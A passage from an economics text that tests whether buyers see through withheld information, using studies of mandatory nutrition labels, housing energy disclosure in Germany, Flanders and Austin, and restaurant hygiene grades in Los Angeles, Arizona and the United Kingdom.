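The effect could be stronger or weaker for reviewers than for receivers in the Berlin game. A comforting error of one rank cost a receiver about 10 cents, whereas a reviewer who overlooks a serious flaw may lose much more. In the distortion formula, doubling the loss from an error halves the distortion. Receivers also could not change a low rank, whereas a reviewer who wants a project to succeed has a reason to find its flaws while someone can still fix them. However, a reviewer who has defended the project in public may also have their self-image at stake. A reviewer whose pay depends on approval may approve a project they privately doubt, which is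 a different problem from failing to see what the missing results imply. Reviewers can also ask for those results, which receivers in the experiment could not do.

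## Compulsory labels on salad dressing and on the energy use of homes

When a law forces sellers to disclose information they had withheld, researchers can check whether buyers had judged those sellers correctly. The best-known case is salad dressing.

The US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 made nutrition labels compulsory on most packaged food from 1994. Until then, makers could choose whether to print one. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, combined nutrition labels with supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. Before it, every low-fat salad dressing had a label, while most of the fattier ones did not. The unlabeled dressings varied widely in fat content. After labels became compulsory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly.

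Unraveling was therefore partial. A shopper who noticed a missing label could safely conclude that the dressing was not low in fat. But many makers of dressings with middling fat content also left off the label, although Mathios describes disclosure in this market as cheap and credible. If unraveling had been complete, only the fattiest dressings would have lacked a label.

### Three dressings without labels

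Whether the fall in sales is evidence that shoppers had failed to see through the missing labels depends on how much fat they had assumed the dressings contained. Suppose three dressings have no label and contain 6, 12 and 18 grams of fat per serving. Shoppers can't tell them apart, so they assume the same amount for all three. Each dressing sells 100 bottles a week, minus 4 for every gram of fat that shoppers think it contains. A new law then requires every bottle to show the true amount, and the three sell 76, 52 and 28 bottles.

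| Fat that shoppers had assumed | Sales of each before | Change for 6 g | Change for 12 g | Change for 18 g | Change for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 g | 68 | +8 | −16 | −40 | −48 |
| 12 g | 52 | +24 | 0 | −24 | 0 |
| 18 g | 28 | +48 | +24 | 0 | +72 |

Shoppers who had assumed 12 grams of fat had correctly inferred the average from the missing labels. Even so, the fattiest dressing loses almost half its sales, because shoppers can now tell which of the three it is. The leanest gains as much as the fattiest loses. Shoppers who had assumed 8 grams were too trusting, and once they see the labels they buy less of the three dressings overall.

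The test for naive buyers is therefore the change in combined sales of all the previously unlabelled products. A fall in sales of the fattiest alone is weak evidence, because it could happen even if shoppers had assumed the worst about unlabelled products. In the table, such shoppers buy as much of the 18-gram dressing as before, but only because each dressing's sales depend solely on its own fat content. In a real shop, the two leaner dressings would draw customers away from the fattiest once their labels appeared.

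Researchers can also use the group's sales to estimate how much of the warranted discount shoppers apply. Suppose the shelf also holds three labeled dressings with 1, 2 and 3 grams of fat, and the average of all six is 7 grams. A shopper who ignores missing labels assumes the unlabeled dressings have 7 grams, while one who draws the right inference assumes 12, their true average. A shopper who assumes 8 has made one fifth of the correction. To estimate that fraction, researchers need to know how strongly shoppers respond to each gram of fat, which they can learn from sales of the labeled dressings.

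If shoppers refuse dressings above a certain fat content, labels can change the group's total sales even when shoppers' beliefs were correct. Someone who refuses anything above 10 grams, and correctly expects 12, buys none of the three before the law but can buy the 6-gram dressing after it. Someone whose limit is 15 grams might have bought any of them before and can now choose one of the two leaner ones. If shoppers switch easily between dressings and their beliefs were correct, labels should raise the group's sales, so some shoppers could have been naive even if the total did not change. But a shopper with a 15-gram limit who likes only the taste of the fattiest dressing will stop buying from the group, and enough shoppers like that could lower the total even though nobody had overrated the group.

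The fall that Mathios found therefore shows that shoppers had not known how much fat individual unlabeled dressings contained, and that some of them cared. The fall could have happened even if shoppers had not underestimated the fat in unlabeled dressings in general.

### Other reasons for the fall

Even a fall in the whole group's sales could have causes other than naive shoppers, because a label may remind people to think about fat. Suppose shoppers had correctly assumed 12 grams, but the new labels make them care more about fat, so that each gram now reduces a dressing's sales by 5 bottles instead of 4. The three dressings then sell 70, 40 and 10 bottles, and the group's total drops from 156 to 120. Shoppers who had wrongly assumed 9 grams, and whose concern about fat never changed, would produce a drop of the same size.

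Tastes may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the law. If Americans were turning against fat in the early 1990s, fatty dressings would have lost sales with or without labels.

The minority of fatty dressings that already had a label can help with both problems. Their labels revealed nothing new about the amount of fat, so their sales should not have fallen because shoppers corrected mistaken beliefs. A general turn against fat would have reduced their sales as much as those of the newly labeled dressings. Greater attention to labels probably would have too, although shoppers may be more likely to notice a new label than one that has been there for years. The most informative comparison is therefore between newly labeled and already labeled dressings with the same amount of fat.

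Manufacturers may also respond to compulsory labels. Trans fat became a compulsory line on the label in 2006, and USDA Economic Research Service's *Consumer Information and Labeling* reports that between 2005 and 2010 the trans fat content of food declined and more products advertised that they had none. A dressing maker may likewise reduce the fat in a recipe before having to print the amount. If researchers sort dressings by their current fat content, a dressing that goes from 18 grams to 12 lowers sales in the fattiest category, even though its customers are still buying the same brand. Sorting by the old recipe avoids this, but the lower-fat recipe may keep customers who would have stopped buying the old one.

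### Cooking oils that already had labels

The same law had a different effect on cooking oil. In *The Importance of Nutrition Labeling and Health Claim Regulation on Product Choice* (1998), Mathios studied a market in which virtually every product already had a nutrition label. All cooking oils contain about 14 grams of fat per serving, but the type of fat differs. Saturated fat raises the risk of heart disease, and replacing it with monounsaturated fat lowers that risk. Makers of canola and olive oil had promoted their products on this basis since the mid-1980s. The Act's rules on health claims took effect in May 1993 and banned such claims on any food with as much total fat as cooking oil. The labels could still list each type of fat.

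Mathios obtained sales data for 20 stores of a fairly upscale chain in New York State. The data cover seven weeks, one every four months from October 1992 to October 1994, with two before the ban and five after it. The average store stocked about 37 oils.

| Average per serving of oil sold | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated fat | 1.47 g | 1.64 g |
| Monounsaturated fat | 6.78 g | 6.50 g |

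The table averages the published figures for the 20 stores. Saturated fat rose in all 20, and monounsaturated fat fell in 17. The change in saturated fat is small in grams because the oils contained only 1 or 2 grams per serving, but the averages imply that oils with 2 grams went from about 47 to 64 percent of the bottles sold. The shift remained after Mathios controlled for prices and promotions. However, the earlier data covered only two weeks, with several oils on sale in each, so unusual promotions could still have distorted the comparison.

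Shoppers could read the type of fat on the label throughout, but many had apparently relied on the advertised claims and chose differently when the claims disappeared. The Act changed both which products had labels and what makers could claim, so a comparison of dressing sales before and after it captures the effects of both changes. And if shoppers can overlook a number printed on the bottle, the effect of a new label may depend on how much attention it attracts as well as how far it corrects their beliefs.

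The oil purchases are also weak evidence against changing tastes as the explanation for the dressing results. Newspapers were praising monounsaturated fat at the time, yet purchases shifted away from it. But a shopper who worries about total fat has no reason to prefer one oil to another, so a turn against fat in general could have reduced sales of fatty dressings without changing which oils people bought.

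### When the front of the package has no grade

Voluntary grades on the front of packages would allow a more direct test. Nutri-Score, which France introduced, grades food from A to E, and the Health Star Rating of Australia and New Zealand runs from half a star to five. Both began as voluntary schemes. When a maker leaves the grade off, the nutrition table on the back still contains most of the figures used to calculate it, so researchers can estimate the missing grade without waiting for a law to require its disclosure.

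Researchers could ask shoppers to guess the grade of a cereal that lacks one. If all cereals average a C and the ungraded ones average a D, a shopper who guesses C has not allowed for the missing grade. Being asked might make people more suspicious than they are in a shop, so the experiment should also record what shoppers choose when nobody mentions the grade. It should distinguish brands that never print grades from those that print them only on some products. A brand may stay out of a grading scheme for reasons unrelated to any one cereal, but a brand that prints a grade on its muesli and not on its chocolate flakes has probably chosen which grade to show.

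### The same test with house prices

House prices suit the group test better than salad dressing sales do in one respect. Nearly every house sells at some price, so if buyers overrate houses whose sellers don't disclose energy use, the prices they pay should reflect the mistake.

Suppose three sellers leave energy use out of their advertisements. Each house would be worth €400,000 if energy were free, and buyers subtract what they expect to spend on energy over the years. The true energy costs are €40,000, €60,000 and €80,000, so buyers who knew them would pay €360,000, €340,000 and €320,000 for the houses.

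| Energy cost buyers had assumed | Price of each before | Efficient house | Middling house | Inefficient house | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €60,000 | €340,000 | +€20,000 | 0 | −€20,000 | 0 |
| €50,000 | €350,000 | +€10,000 | −€10,000 | −€30,000 | −€10,000 |
| €40,000 | €360,000 | 0 | −€20,000 | −€40,000 | −€20,000 |

If buyers already judge silence correctly, compulsory disclosure spreads prices out but does not change their average. Mense (2018) proves this for rented homes in *What is the Information Value of Energy Efficiency Certificates in Buildings?* In Mense's model, owners of efficient homes pay for a certificate, other owners stay silent, and tenants correctly infer the average energy use of the silent owners' homes. When a law makes certificates compulsory, rents rise for some of those homes and fall for others, and the changes cancel out. The only overall effect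 in the short run is that more owners must pay for certificates.

Researchers studying housing therefore have to ask two questions. The first is whether prices respond more strongly to efficiency after disclosure, which shows whether buyers had lacked information about particular homes. The second is whether the average price falls for homes whose sellers had stayed silent, which would suggest that buyers had overrated those homes as a group.

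### Asking prices in Germany

Since May 1, 2014, German sellers have had to state a house's energy consumption per square meter in their advertisements. Frondel, Gerster and Vance (2020) used this change to study asking prices in *The Power of Mandatory Quality Disclosure*. Their main hypothesis, set out in an earlier version of the same title, is close to the group test. It was that mandatory disclosure should lower the prices of houses whose owners would not have disclosed voluntarily.

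The data came from the property website ImmobilienScout24. Gerster, Frondel and Vance (2019) also supply Berlin sale prices from January 2013 onward in the article's replication code. Owners who disclose voluntarily may differ from those who don't, for example because they have just renovated. The researchers therefore compared advertisements for the same house over time and used an instrumental-variable method to isolate the owners who disclosed only because of the law.

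Owners lowered their asking prices when they disclosed energy use, especially if the law had compelled them to disclose. The estimate for compelled owners is an average across people who would otherwise have stayed silent, so it is much closer to the group test than a fall in asking prices for the least efficient houses would be. It suggests that buyers had overrated the homes of silent sellers, or at least that the sellers thought so.

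*The mandate to disclose energy performance lowers house prices* (2017), a summary of the research by the German economic research institute RWI, reports that inefficient houses became cheaper and that efficient ones did not change in price. If no owner in either group had previously disclosed, this would match the last row of the table, where buyers assume that all houses with undisclosed energy performance are as good as the best of them. But many owners of efficient houses had probably disclosed already, so buyers learned nothing new about those houses from the mandatory disclosure. If the owners of 80 of every 100 efficient houses had disclosed and the other 20 houses gained 4 percent, the average gain would be only 0.8 percent and easy to miss. The estimate for owners compelled to disclose is therefore the better evidence.

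The estimate uses asking prices, which reflect what owners expect buyers to think and may differ from final prices. It also leaves out owners who stayed silent despite the law. Printing a high energy figure in an advertisement may also make buyers care more about energy, which would lower prices even if buyers had judged silence correctly. The direction of the change suggests that buyers had applied less than the full discount to silent houses, but calculating what share of it they applied would also require knowing how those houses had been priced relative to the average house.

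### New labels without new information

Evidence from Flanders shows that attention alone may move house prices. Damen and van Kempen (2023) studied two changes there in *Mandatory energy efficiency disclosure policies and house prices*. From November 2008, sellers had to provide a certificate with an estimate of the home's energy use in kilowatt-hours per square meter. From January 2019, the certificate also carried a letter grade, from A+ for a home that uses no net energy to F for one that uses more than 500 kilowatt-hours per square meter a year.

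The first change gave buyers a number they had not had before, but it had no measurable effect on how strongly prices reflected energy use. Damen and van Kempen compared homes with and without certificates by estimating each home's score from estate agents' records of its glazing, heating and other features. With controls for housing characteristics and location, homes with 10 percent higher estimated energy use sold for about 2 percent less in the months around the change, and this relationship was about the same before and after. Buyers seem to have been able to judge efficiency from what they saw, although they may have noticed the features used in the estimate and missed others.

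The second change added no information, because anyone could work out the letter from the number. Even so, the discount for homes graded D or F, relative to those graded B, grew. If a letter can lower the price of an inefficient home whose score was already public, part of the German price fall could also come from making energy use more noticeable.

*The capitalization of energy efficiency* (Aydin, Brounen and Kok, 2020) found that in the Netherlands, a 10 percent improvement in energy efficiency raised a home's value by about 2.2 percent, whether or not the home had a certificate. Dutch buyers, too, seem to have had other ways of finding out how efficient a home was.

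German tenants may be in the same position. Mense followed rental buildings listed on three large websites between 2011 and 2018, a period that includes the 2014 law and the introduction of fines in May 2015. Mense compared the same buildings before and after they had certificates, to separate the value of being efficient from the value of having a certificate to prove it. The certificate added almost nothing, and even the upper end of the margin of error was less than a tenth of what a kilowatt-hour typically costs. Further analysis suggested that savings on energy raised rents about one for one, so tenants were already paying for efficiency. Prospective tenants can see, for example, whether the windows are double-glazed.

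Tenants who can judge each apartment themselves have little need to infer anything from a missing certificate. A seller's silence is a test of buyers' skepticism only if they can't easily find the fact elsewhere. Mense expects house buyers to learn even more than tenants because they inspect more thoroughly, but this is hard to reconcile with the fall in asking prices. The explanation may be that owners set the asking price before anyone has visited the house, when buyers have only the advertisement to judge by.

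### Energy audits in Austin

The most detailed housing study comes from Austin, Texas. Since June 2009, anyone selling a home there that is at least ten years old has had to give buyers an energy audit. A technician spends about an hour checking the windows, attic insulation, air ducts and heating and cooling, and charges $100 to $300. The technician must send the results to the city's electric utility, which publishes them, so sellers can't hide a bad result.

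Myers, Puller and West (2022), in *Mandatory Energy Efficiency Disclosure in Housing Markets*, compared homes in the city with nearby homes outside its limits, which had the same utility but no audit requirement. They used about 106,000 sales from 1997 to 2014. They ranked the efficiency of homes built in the same year by how much electricity each had used per square foot before the law, so improvements that sellers made in response to the law could not raise a home's rank. Some sellers did make such improvements. The average rebate for energy improvements in the two years before a sale rose by about $13, or 31 percent of its later average.

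After the law, home prices in Austin reflected energy efficiency more strongly. A home ten percentage points higher in the efficiency ranking gained an extra 0.8 percent in price, compared with the pattern outside the city. If the audits caused the whole change, the effect among homes audited because of the law was 1.8 percent, or about $4,500 for a home that would save its owner about $153 a year in energy. Myers and colleagues conclude that buyers had lacked information and valued it when they got it.

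To test whether the law had only made people in Austin think more about energy, the researchers looked at homes built from 1999 to 2005, which were too new to need an audit when the law began. The corresponding increase for those homes was 0.35 percent and not statistically significant. This suggests that the effect came from the information in the audits rather than from greater attention to energy, though the two estimates are so imprecise that the difference between them could be due to chance.

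None of this shows that buyers had overrated silent sellers. The result concerns the price gap between efficient and inefficient homes, which would widen even if buyers had been right on average. The preferred statistical model also controls for each month's overall price level inside and outside the city, so it can't detect whether homes in Austin became cheaper as a group.

Buyers could also infer little from a missing audit. About 60 percent of sellers in Austin and 15 percent outside the city obtained one. The rule was barely enforced, with only one penalty case on record, so sellers of inefficient homes could easily have stayed silent. Yet the most efficient tenth of homes was less than 5 percentage points more likely to have an audit than the least efficient tenth. If the audit rate had risen steadily by 5 points from the least to the most efficient home, homes without an audit would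 have been about one percentile point less efficient than average. By the researchers' estimate of what efficiency is worth, a buyer who ignored a missing audit would then have overvalued the home by only about $500, when the average home sold for $244,000.

Myers and colleagues argue that many sellers did not know how efficient their own homes were. The unraveling argument depends on sellers knowing this. The researchers tested how far costs alone could explain the pattern. In their simulation, audits cost sellers $200 on average, including inconvenience, with variation between sellers. For every seller to have been informed and to have chosen rationally, the standard deviation of these costs would have to be at least $5,900. That is hard to believe for an hour's visit during a sale that already involves open houses and inspections. With a standard deviation of $800, at most about 55 percent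 of sellers could have been informed.

Buyers did not seem to influence the decision either, since most audits took place within days of the seller signing with an agent. But the simulation assumes that sellers knew what buyers would pay for efficiency. Sellers who understood how efficient their homes were, but thought buyers wouldn't care, might also have decided on other grounds, such as whether they felt obliged to obey the law. The ranking by electricity use is also imprecise because it partly reflects residents' habits, which would make the link between efficiency and disclosure look weaker than it was.

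### Silence where disclosure is compulsory

Many sellers don't disclose even where the law requires it. In Flanders, 91 percent of homes sold around the 2019 change had a valid certificate when listed, but Damen and van Kempen note that 80 percent of homes in the Dutch data had none. In *Green Signals* (2024), Amaral, Soufflet and colleagues examined millions of listings in Germany and found higher prices and rents for efficient homes. According to idw's press release about that research, *Energy efficiency renovations pay off in sales prices and rents* (2024), certificates were still missing in half of all cases a decade after they became compulsory.

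Weak enforcement makes it harder for buyers to interpret an owner's silence, because some owners are hiding a bad rating while others forget, don't know the rule or, as in Austin, have never learned their home's rating. A buyer who assumes that every silent owner is risking a fine to hide a terrible rating would be too harsh if many owners have these other reasons.

Portland, Oregon, requires sellers to obtain an energy assessment and then publish it in the listing, and having two steps helps to separate the two groups. Breshears (2022), in *Is Mandatory Disclosure Really Mandatory?*, found that 64 percent of sellers obtained an assessment and that 72 percent of those published it. The remaining 28 percent had paid for an assessment and left it out, so unlike silent sellers in Austin, they had the information. If their scores were clearly worse than average, comparing those scores with the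 prices buyers paid would show how much of the warranted discount buyers had applied.

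## Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles, Arizona and the United Kingdom

A recently inspected restaurant knows its grade, whereas many home sellers in Austin did not know how energy-efficient their homes were. Inspectors also keep the results on file, so researchers can often look up a grade that a restaurant didn't disclose. Diners can't see most of the kitchen, but they can infer something about its hygiene from a missing grade.

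### Grade cards in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county government voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades, and inspectors began issuing grade cards on January 16, 1998. Each restaurant started with 100 points and lost some for each violation, such as 5 for food at the wrong temperature and 3 for evidence of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. If the score was below 70, the card showed the number instead of a letter.

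Each of the 88 cities in Los Angeles County could decide whether to require restaurants to display their grade cards in the window. Inspectors gave a card to every restaurant they visited, but owners in cities without the requirement could choose not to display it. By the end of 1998, 80 percent of restaurants were in cities that had made display compulsory.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used the delay to compare compulsory with voluntary display of grade cards. They had inspection records and quarterly revenue for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Average scores rose from about 75 in early 1997 to 90 in late 1998, but much of the rise came from changes in the scoring rules. After allowing for those changes, they estimate that the cards raised scores by 4.4 points where display was compulsory and by 3.3 points where it was voluntary. Part of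 this increase came from lenient inspectors. Scores bunched at exactly 90 once the cards arrived, which suggests that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A.

Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene grade. The next table shows how revenue changed for each grade once restaurants had cards. The figures for B and C are sums of the published coefficients.

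| Grade | Display compulsory | Display voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| A | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| B | +0.7% | +3.0% |
| C | −1.0% | +0.9% |

### What diners made of an empty window

In cities where display was compulsory, the cards raised revenue by five percentage points more at A restaurants than at B restaurants. Where it was voluntary, the difference was 0.3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data do not show which restaurants in those cities displayed their cards, but those with a B had an obvious reason not to. If diners had taken a missing card as a sign of a B or worse, hiding a B would not have helped.

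Jin and Leslie suggest that diners misunderstood the rules. News coverage had stressed that restaurants had to display their grades, without explaining that display was voluntary in many cities. Diners who saw no card could assume that the inspector had not yet come and that the restaurant might well deserve an A. Such diners noticed the missing card but had an innocent explanation for it, like the investors in Dye's model who think a quiet manager may have no news.

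At first, a restaurant with an empty window had probably not received a card yet. On an average day in the first quarter of 1998, 85 percent of restaurants had no card. By the last quarter, only 4 percent had none, while 34 percent had a card and were free to hide it. If a third of those hid it, hidden cards would account for nearly three quarters of the empty windows. The revenue estimates combine the whole year, so they can't show whether diners became more suspicious as the innocent explanation became less likely.

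The table's two columns allow a rough version of the group test for naive buyers. B restaurants gained 2.3 points less under compulsory display than under voluntary display, and C restaurants 1.9 points less. If most of the restaurants that didn't display their grades voluntarily had a B or a C, this suggests that diners had overrated them as a group, but some restaurants with an A may also not have displayed theirs. The main estimates also have standard errors of about 1.5 points, so differences this small could be chance.

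Hygiene scores rose about three quarters as much in cities where displaying the grade was voluntary as in cities where it was compulsory. This could be a sign of unraveling, if restaurants cleaned up because they expected diners to avoid places that displayed no grade. Jin and Leslie don't treat the rise as strong evidence for or against unraveling, because restaurants could see that display would probably become compulsory. The revenue figures make it more likely that restaurants were preparing for compulsory display, since a B barely reduced revenue in the voluntary cities.

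Before 1998, restaurants with good results had not put them on a poster. Lying on one would have been risky, because a customer could ask to see the official report. Jin and Leslie think restaurants may have needed a standard format before disclosure was worthwhile. A diner who has never seen a hygiene score in a window has no reason to notice that one is missing.

### The dispute over hospital admissions

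Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory display cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent, and voluntary display by 13 percent. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and foodborne illnesses with other digestive disorders. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified debates about such schemes and found that officials and commentators cited Jin and Leslie's health result in 61 percent of them.

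Ho and colleagues had planned to build on the result in a randomized trial in Seattle. After collecting more years of data, they found that the largest salmonella outbreak recorded in California had hit the south of the state shortly before Los Angeles introduced grade cards. The outbreak peaked around 1994, and its main cause appears to have been contamination at one large egg ranch. Northern California largely escaped it. Illness in Los Angeles was therefore already falling from an unusually high level when the county introduced the cards, and it fell just as far in neighboring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

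| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied the original statistical model to the other southern counties, none of which had changed its grading rules in those years. The model produced the same "effect" of grade cards there. It also assumed that foodborne illnesses and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but one was falling and the other rising. When Ho and colleagues dropped that assumption and used southern California as the comparison, the effect of the cards disappeared.

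In a published reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) report that admissions in Los Angeles did fall compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answer that southern California covers 55,000 square miles, that the decline began in 1994, and that the supposed effect appears throughout the region as early as the first quarter of 1998. By Jin and Leslie's own count, most restaurants in Los Angeles itself had no card then, so the outbreak is a much more likely explanation.

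Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, and the only evidence on how diners interpret a missing card comes from revenue. But the dispute removes the best evidence that higher scores meant cleaner kitchens. The remaining evidence is mainly a 19 percent fall in violations involving the building, such as poor ventilation or broken lavatories, which an inspector would find harder to overlook.

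### Silent restaurants in Arizona

In October 2011, Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, introduced hygiene grades that restaurants could decline. An inspector arrives unannounced and, before inspecting anything, asks the manager whether the restaurant wants a letter grade from A to D posted on the county's website. If the manager agrees, the county posts the grade, whatever it is, and gives the restaurant a card, which it may display. If the manager refuses, the website shows "not participating" instead of a grade. The website still lists every violation, so readers can work out the missing grade by clicking once more and counting the violations.

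Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, collected the records of about 65,000 inspections up to March 2013 and calculated the grades that restaurants that disclosed no grade would have received.

| | A | B | C or D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inspections with a grade posted online | 66% | 49% | 30% |
| Make-up of the silent group | 49% | 36% | 14% |
| Make-up of all inspections | 62% | 30% | 9% |

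The last row is calculated from the published counts. Overall, 58 percent of inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with better grades disclosed more often, but half of those that did not disclose would have had an A.

Silence was therefore only a slightly bad sign. If an A counts as 3, a B as 2 and a C or D as 1, all inspections averaged 2.53 and those of silent restaurants averaged 2.35. A diner who ignored a missing grade would have overrated the restaurant by less than a fifth of a grade on average. A diner who followed the unraveling argument and assumed a C or D would have marked it down more than eight times as much as was warranted. Silence mattered more to someone worried mainly about the worst restaurants, since a silent restaurant was about three times as likely to deserve a C or D as one that had agreed to a grade.

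Even restaurants that disclosed their grade often did not post it in the window. A research assistant visited 26 restaurants in one neighborhood and found a card on display in seven, all with an A. Another 14 had a grade online but no card on display, and eight of those grades were also As. So at least eight of the 19 restaurants without a card had an A that they did not display, although one neighborhood may not be typical.

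### Why the cleanest restaurants disclosed less

Practical obstacles can explain why some good restaurants stay silent. Disclosure was free, but the manager may have been out, or may not have wanted to decide on the spot. Even with such obstacles, the best restaurants should disclose at least as often as the rest. Bederson and colleagues used each restaurant's latest inspection to split each grade into a better and a worse half, based on the number and seriousness of violations. An A+ here means no violations, and an A− means one to three minor ones.

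| | A+ | A− | B+ | B− | C/D+ | C/D− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade posted online | 60% | 67% | 47% | 42% | 30% | 23% |

The disclosure rate falls steadily from A− downward, but restaurants with a spotless inspection disclosed less often than those with small faults. Bederson and colleagues attribute this to countersignaling, an idea from a 2002 paper by Feltovich, Harbaugh and To. A good sender countersignals by choosing not to show evidence that merely decent senders are eager to show. This can work only if the receiver has another, imperfect source of information. In an example from that paper, a brilliant job candidate doesn't mention a high grade average, trusting a recommendation letter to show their ability. A fairly good candidate mentions the grades because they can't be sure the letter will be strong enough.

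Suppose there are equal numbers of spotless, decent and poor restaurants, and a meal at each is worth $20, $16 and $4 to a diner who knows which is which. Spotless and decent restaurants both get an A, while poor ones get a B. Diners also see online reviews, which are good for 90 percent of spotless restaurants, 50 percent of decent ones and 10 percent of poor ones. Each restaurant must decide whether to post its grade before it knows whether its reviews will be good.

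If only the decent restaurants post an A, diners will pay $16 at a restaurant that posts one. A restaurant that posts no grade is then either spotless or poor. If its reviews are good, the chance that it is spotless is 90 percent, so diners will pay 0.9 × $20 + 0.1 × $4, or $18.40. If its reviews are bad, that chance is 10 percent, so they will pay $5.60.

| Restaurant | Average price if it stays silent | Price if it posts its grade |
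|---|---|---|
| Spotless | $17.12 | $16.00 |
| Decent | $12.00 | $16.00 |
| Poor | $6.88 | $4.00 |

No restaurant gains by changing its choice. Spotless restaurants can stay silent because their reviews will probably be good, whereas a decent restaurant that stayed silent would have an even chance of looking like a poor one. The best and worst restaurants both stay silent, even though diners have made no mistake. The average silent restaurant is worth $12, compared with $13.33 for all restaurants, but a silent restaurant with good reviews is worth more than one with an A in the window.

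Ordinary disclosure is also an equilibrium with the same numbers. If diners assume that every silent restaurant is poor, both spotless and decent restaurants will post their A grades. Spotless restaurants then earn $18.38 on average, because diners can combine the grade with the reviews. This is more than they earn by countersignaling. But the outcome depends on what diners expect silence to mean, so spotless restaurants can end up silent even though they would earn more under disclosure.

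### Countersignaling and its rivals

If the explanation is right, the cleanest restaurants should choose not to disclose mainly when they can count on good reviews. Bederson and colleagues matched 42 percent of the restaurants to Yelp, a website where customers review businesses. The table shows how much less likely an A+ restaurant was to disclose than an A− one, calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

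| Restaurants compared | Gap in disclosure, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Not on Yelp | 0 |
| On Yelp | 11.5 |
| On Yelp, with 60 reviews or fewer | 3 |
| On Yelp, with more than 60 reviews | 30 |
| On Yelp, with fewer than 4 stars | 2 |
| On Yelp, with 4 stars or more | 17.5 |

Among restaurants with a B, the better ones did not hold back when they had many reviews or good ones.

Diners may already know that a popular restaurant is clean, so it has no need to post its grade. Bederson and colleagues reply that prior knowledge should then have discouraged B restaurants from disclosing too. This is not fully convincing, because a B is not much to advertise and a popular restaurant might decline to post it for other reasons. The A− restaurants provide better evidence against the explanation. Those with many reviews were, if anything, slightly more likely to post their grades than those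 with few, though diners should have known as much about them as about popular A restaurants.

The data go against the explanation that managers stayed silent because they feared a bad result. They did have to decide whether to disclose before the inspection, and only 73 percent of restaurants that had received an A the time before received another. But A-grade restaurants that disclosed had slightly more variable records than those that did not, and a variable record did not make restaurants less likely to disclose. The data also go against the idea that managers avoided disclosing an A because it would make silence look worse next time, since restaurants whose last posted grade was an A were much more likely to disclose again.

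Managers can countersignal only if they foresee whether the inspector will find no fault or one small one, which is a finer distinction than the letter grade. When Bederson and colleagues sorted restaurants by their previous inspection result, which managers already knew, A+ restaurants still disclosed less often than A− ones, but by only 2 percentage points.

Countersignaling can also explain only a small part of the silence. A third of the A− restaurants declined a grade, which the theory does not explain. If the same share of A+ restaurants declined for similarly ordinary reasons, such as an absent manager, countersignaling would account for about 7 percentage points of the A+ restaurants' 40 percent refusal rate.

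The data cover only what restaurants did. Bederson and colleagues leave open whether diners can interpret a countersignal, and point out that receivers in the number game struggled with a simpler inference. In the American Economic Association's *When less is more* (2018), Jin doubts that voluntary disclosure serves diners well, because they have to work out which of the restaurants that withhold their grades are clean, when inspections were meant to make that easy.

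### Stickers in the United Kingdom

The Food Standards Agency's hygiene scheme rates food businesses in England, Wales and Northern Ireland from 0 to 5 and gives them a sticker showing the result. Wales made displaying the sticker compulsory in 2013 and Northern Ireland did so in 2016, while England left the choice to businesses. The agency also publishes the ratings online, so researchers can record which English businesses don't display a sticker and look up their ratings.

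We can learn as little about customers from display rates here as we could about receivers from disclosure rates in the number game. Suppose that 70 of 100 businesses have a 5, 20 have a 4 and 10 have a 2, and that 80, 50 and 20 percent of these groups, respectively, show their stickers. The 32 businesses without stickers then have an average rating of 3.9, compared with 4.5 for all 100, and 14 of them have a 5. A customer who assumes that a business without a sticker has a 2 is further off, on average, than one who doesn't notice the missing sticker and assumes the overall average of 4.5.

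A missing hygiene sticker is more suspicious in Wales than in England, where display is voluntary. A Welsh business that has a rating but does not display it is breaking the law, so there are fewer innocent explanations. Customers who confuse the two regimes may be too trusting or too suspicious. Diners in Los Angeles seem to have been too trusting because they thought that display was compulsory everywhere and that a missing card meant the restaurant had not been inspected. An English customer who also thought display was compulsory might instead conclude that the business was hiding a terrible rating.

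Researchers can't separate these errors by asking only whether people would avoid a business without a sticker, because someone may stay away while assuming a rating of 4, or go in while assuming a 2. As with the ungraded cereals, researchers have to ask what rating people assume.

### Misreading the grades on display

Diners who correctly guess a missing grade still need to know what it means. Kim and Martin (2021), in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, tested whether people understand San Francisco's hygiene scores, which run from 0 to 100 and which restaurants must display. In January 2020, they asked 1,149 Californians online how many of 100 restaurants with a given score would have a high-risk violation, the most serious kind. Participants could earn a dollar for a guess within 5 of the truth. The table shows the answers of the 379 who received no extra information.

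| Score | Actual share with a high-risk violation | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| 96–100 | 0% | 13% |
| 91–95 | 18% | 14% |
| 86–90 | 27% | 18% |
| 81–85 | 76% | 22% |
| 76–80 | 80% | 27% |
| 71–75 | 91% | 33% |

People knew that lower scores were worse but had little idea how much worse. From the top row to the bottom, the actual risk rises by 91 percentage points, while the average guess rises by 20. The actual risk jumps most just below a score of 86, where the average guess hardly changes.

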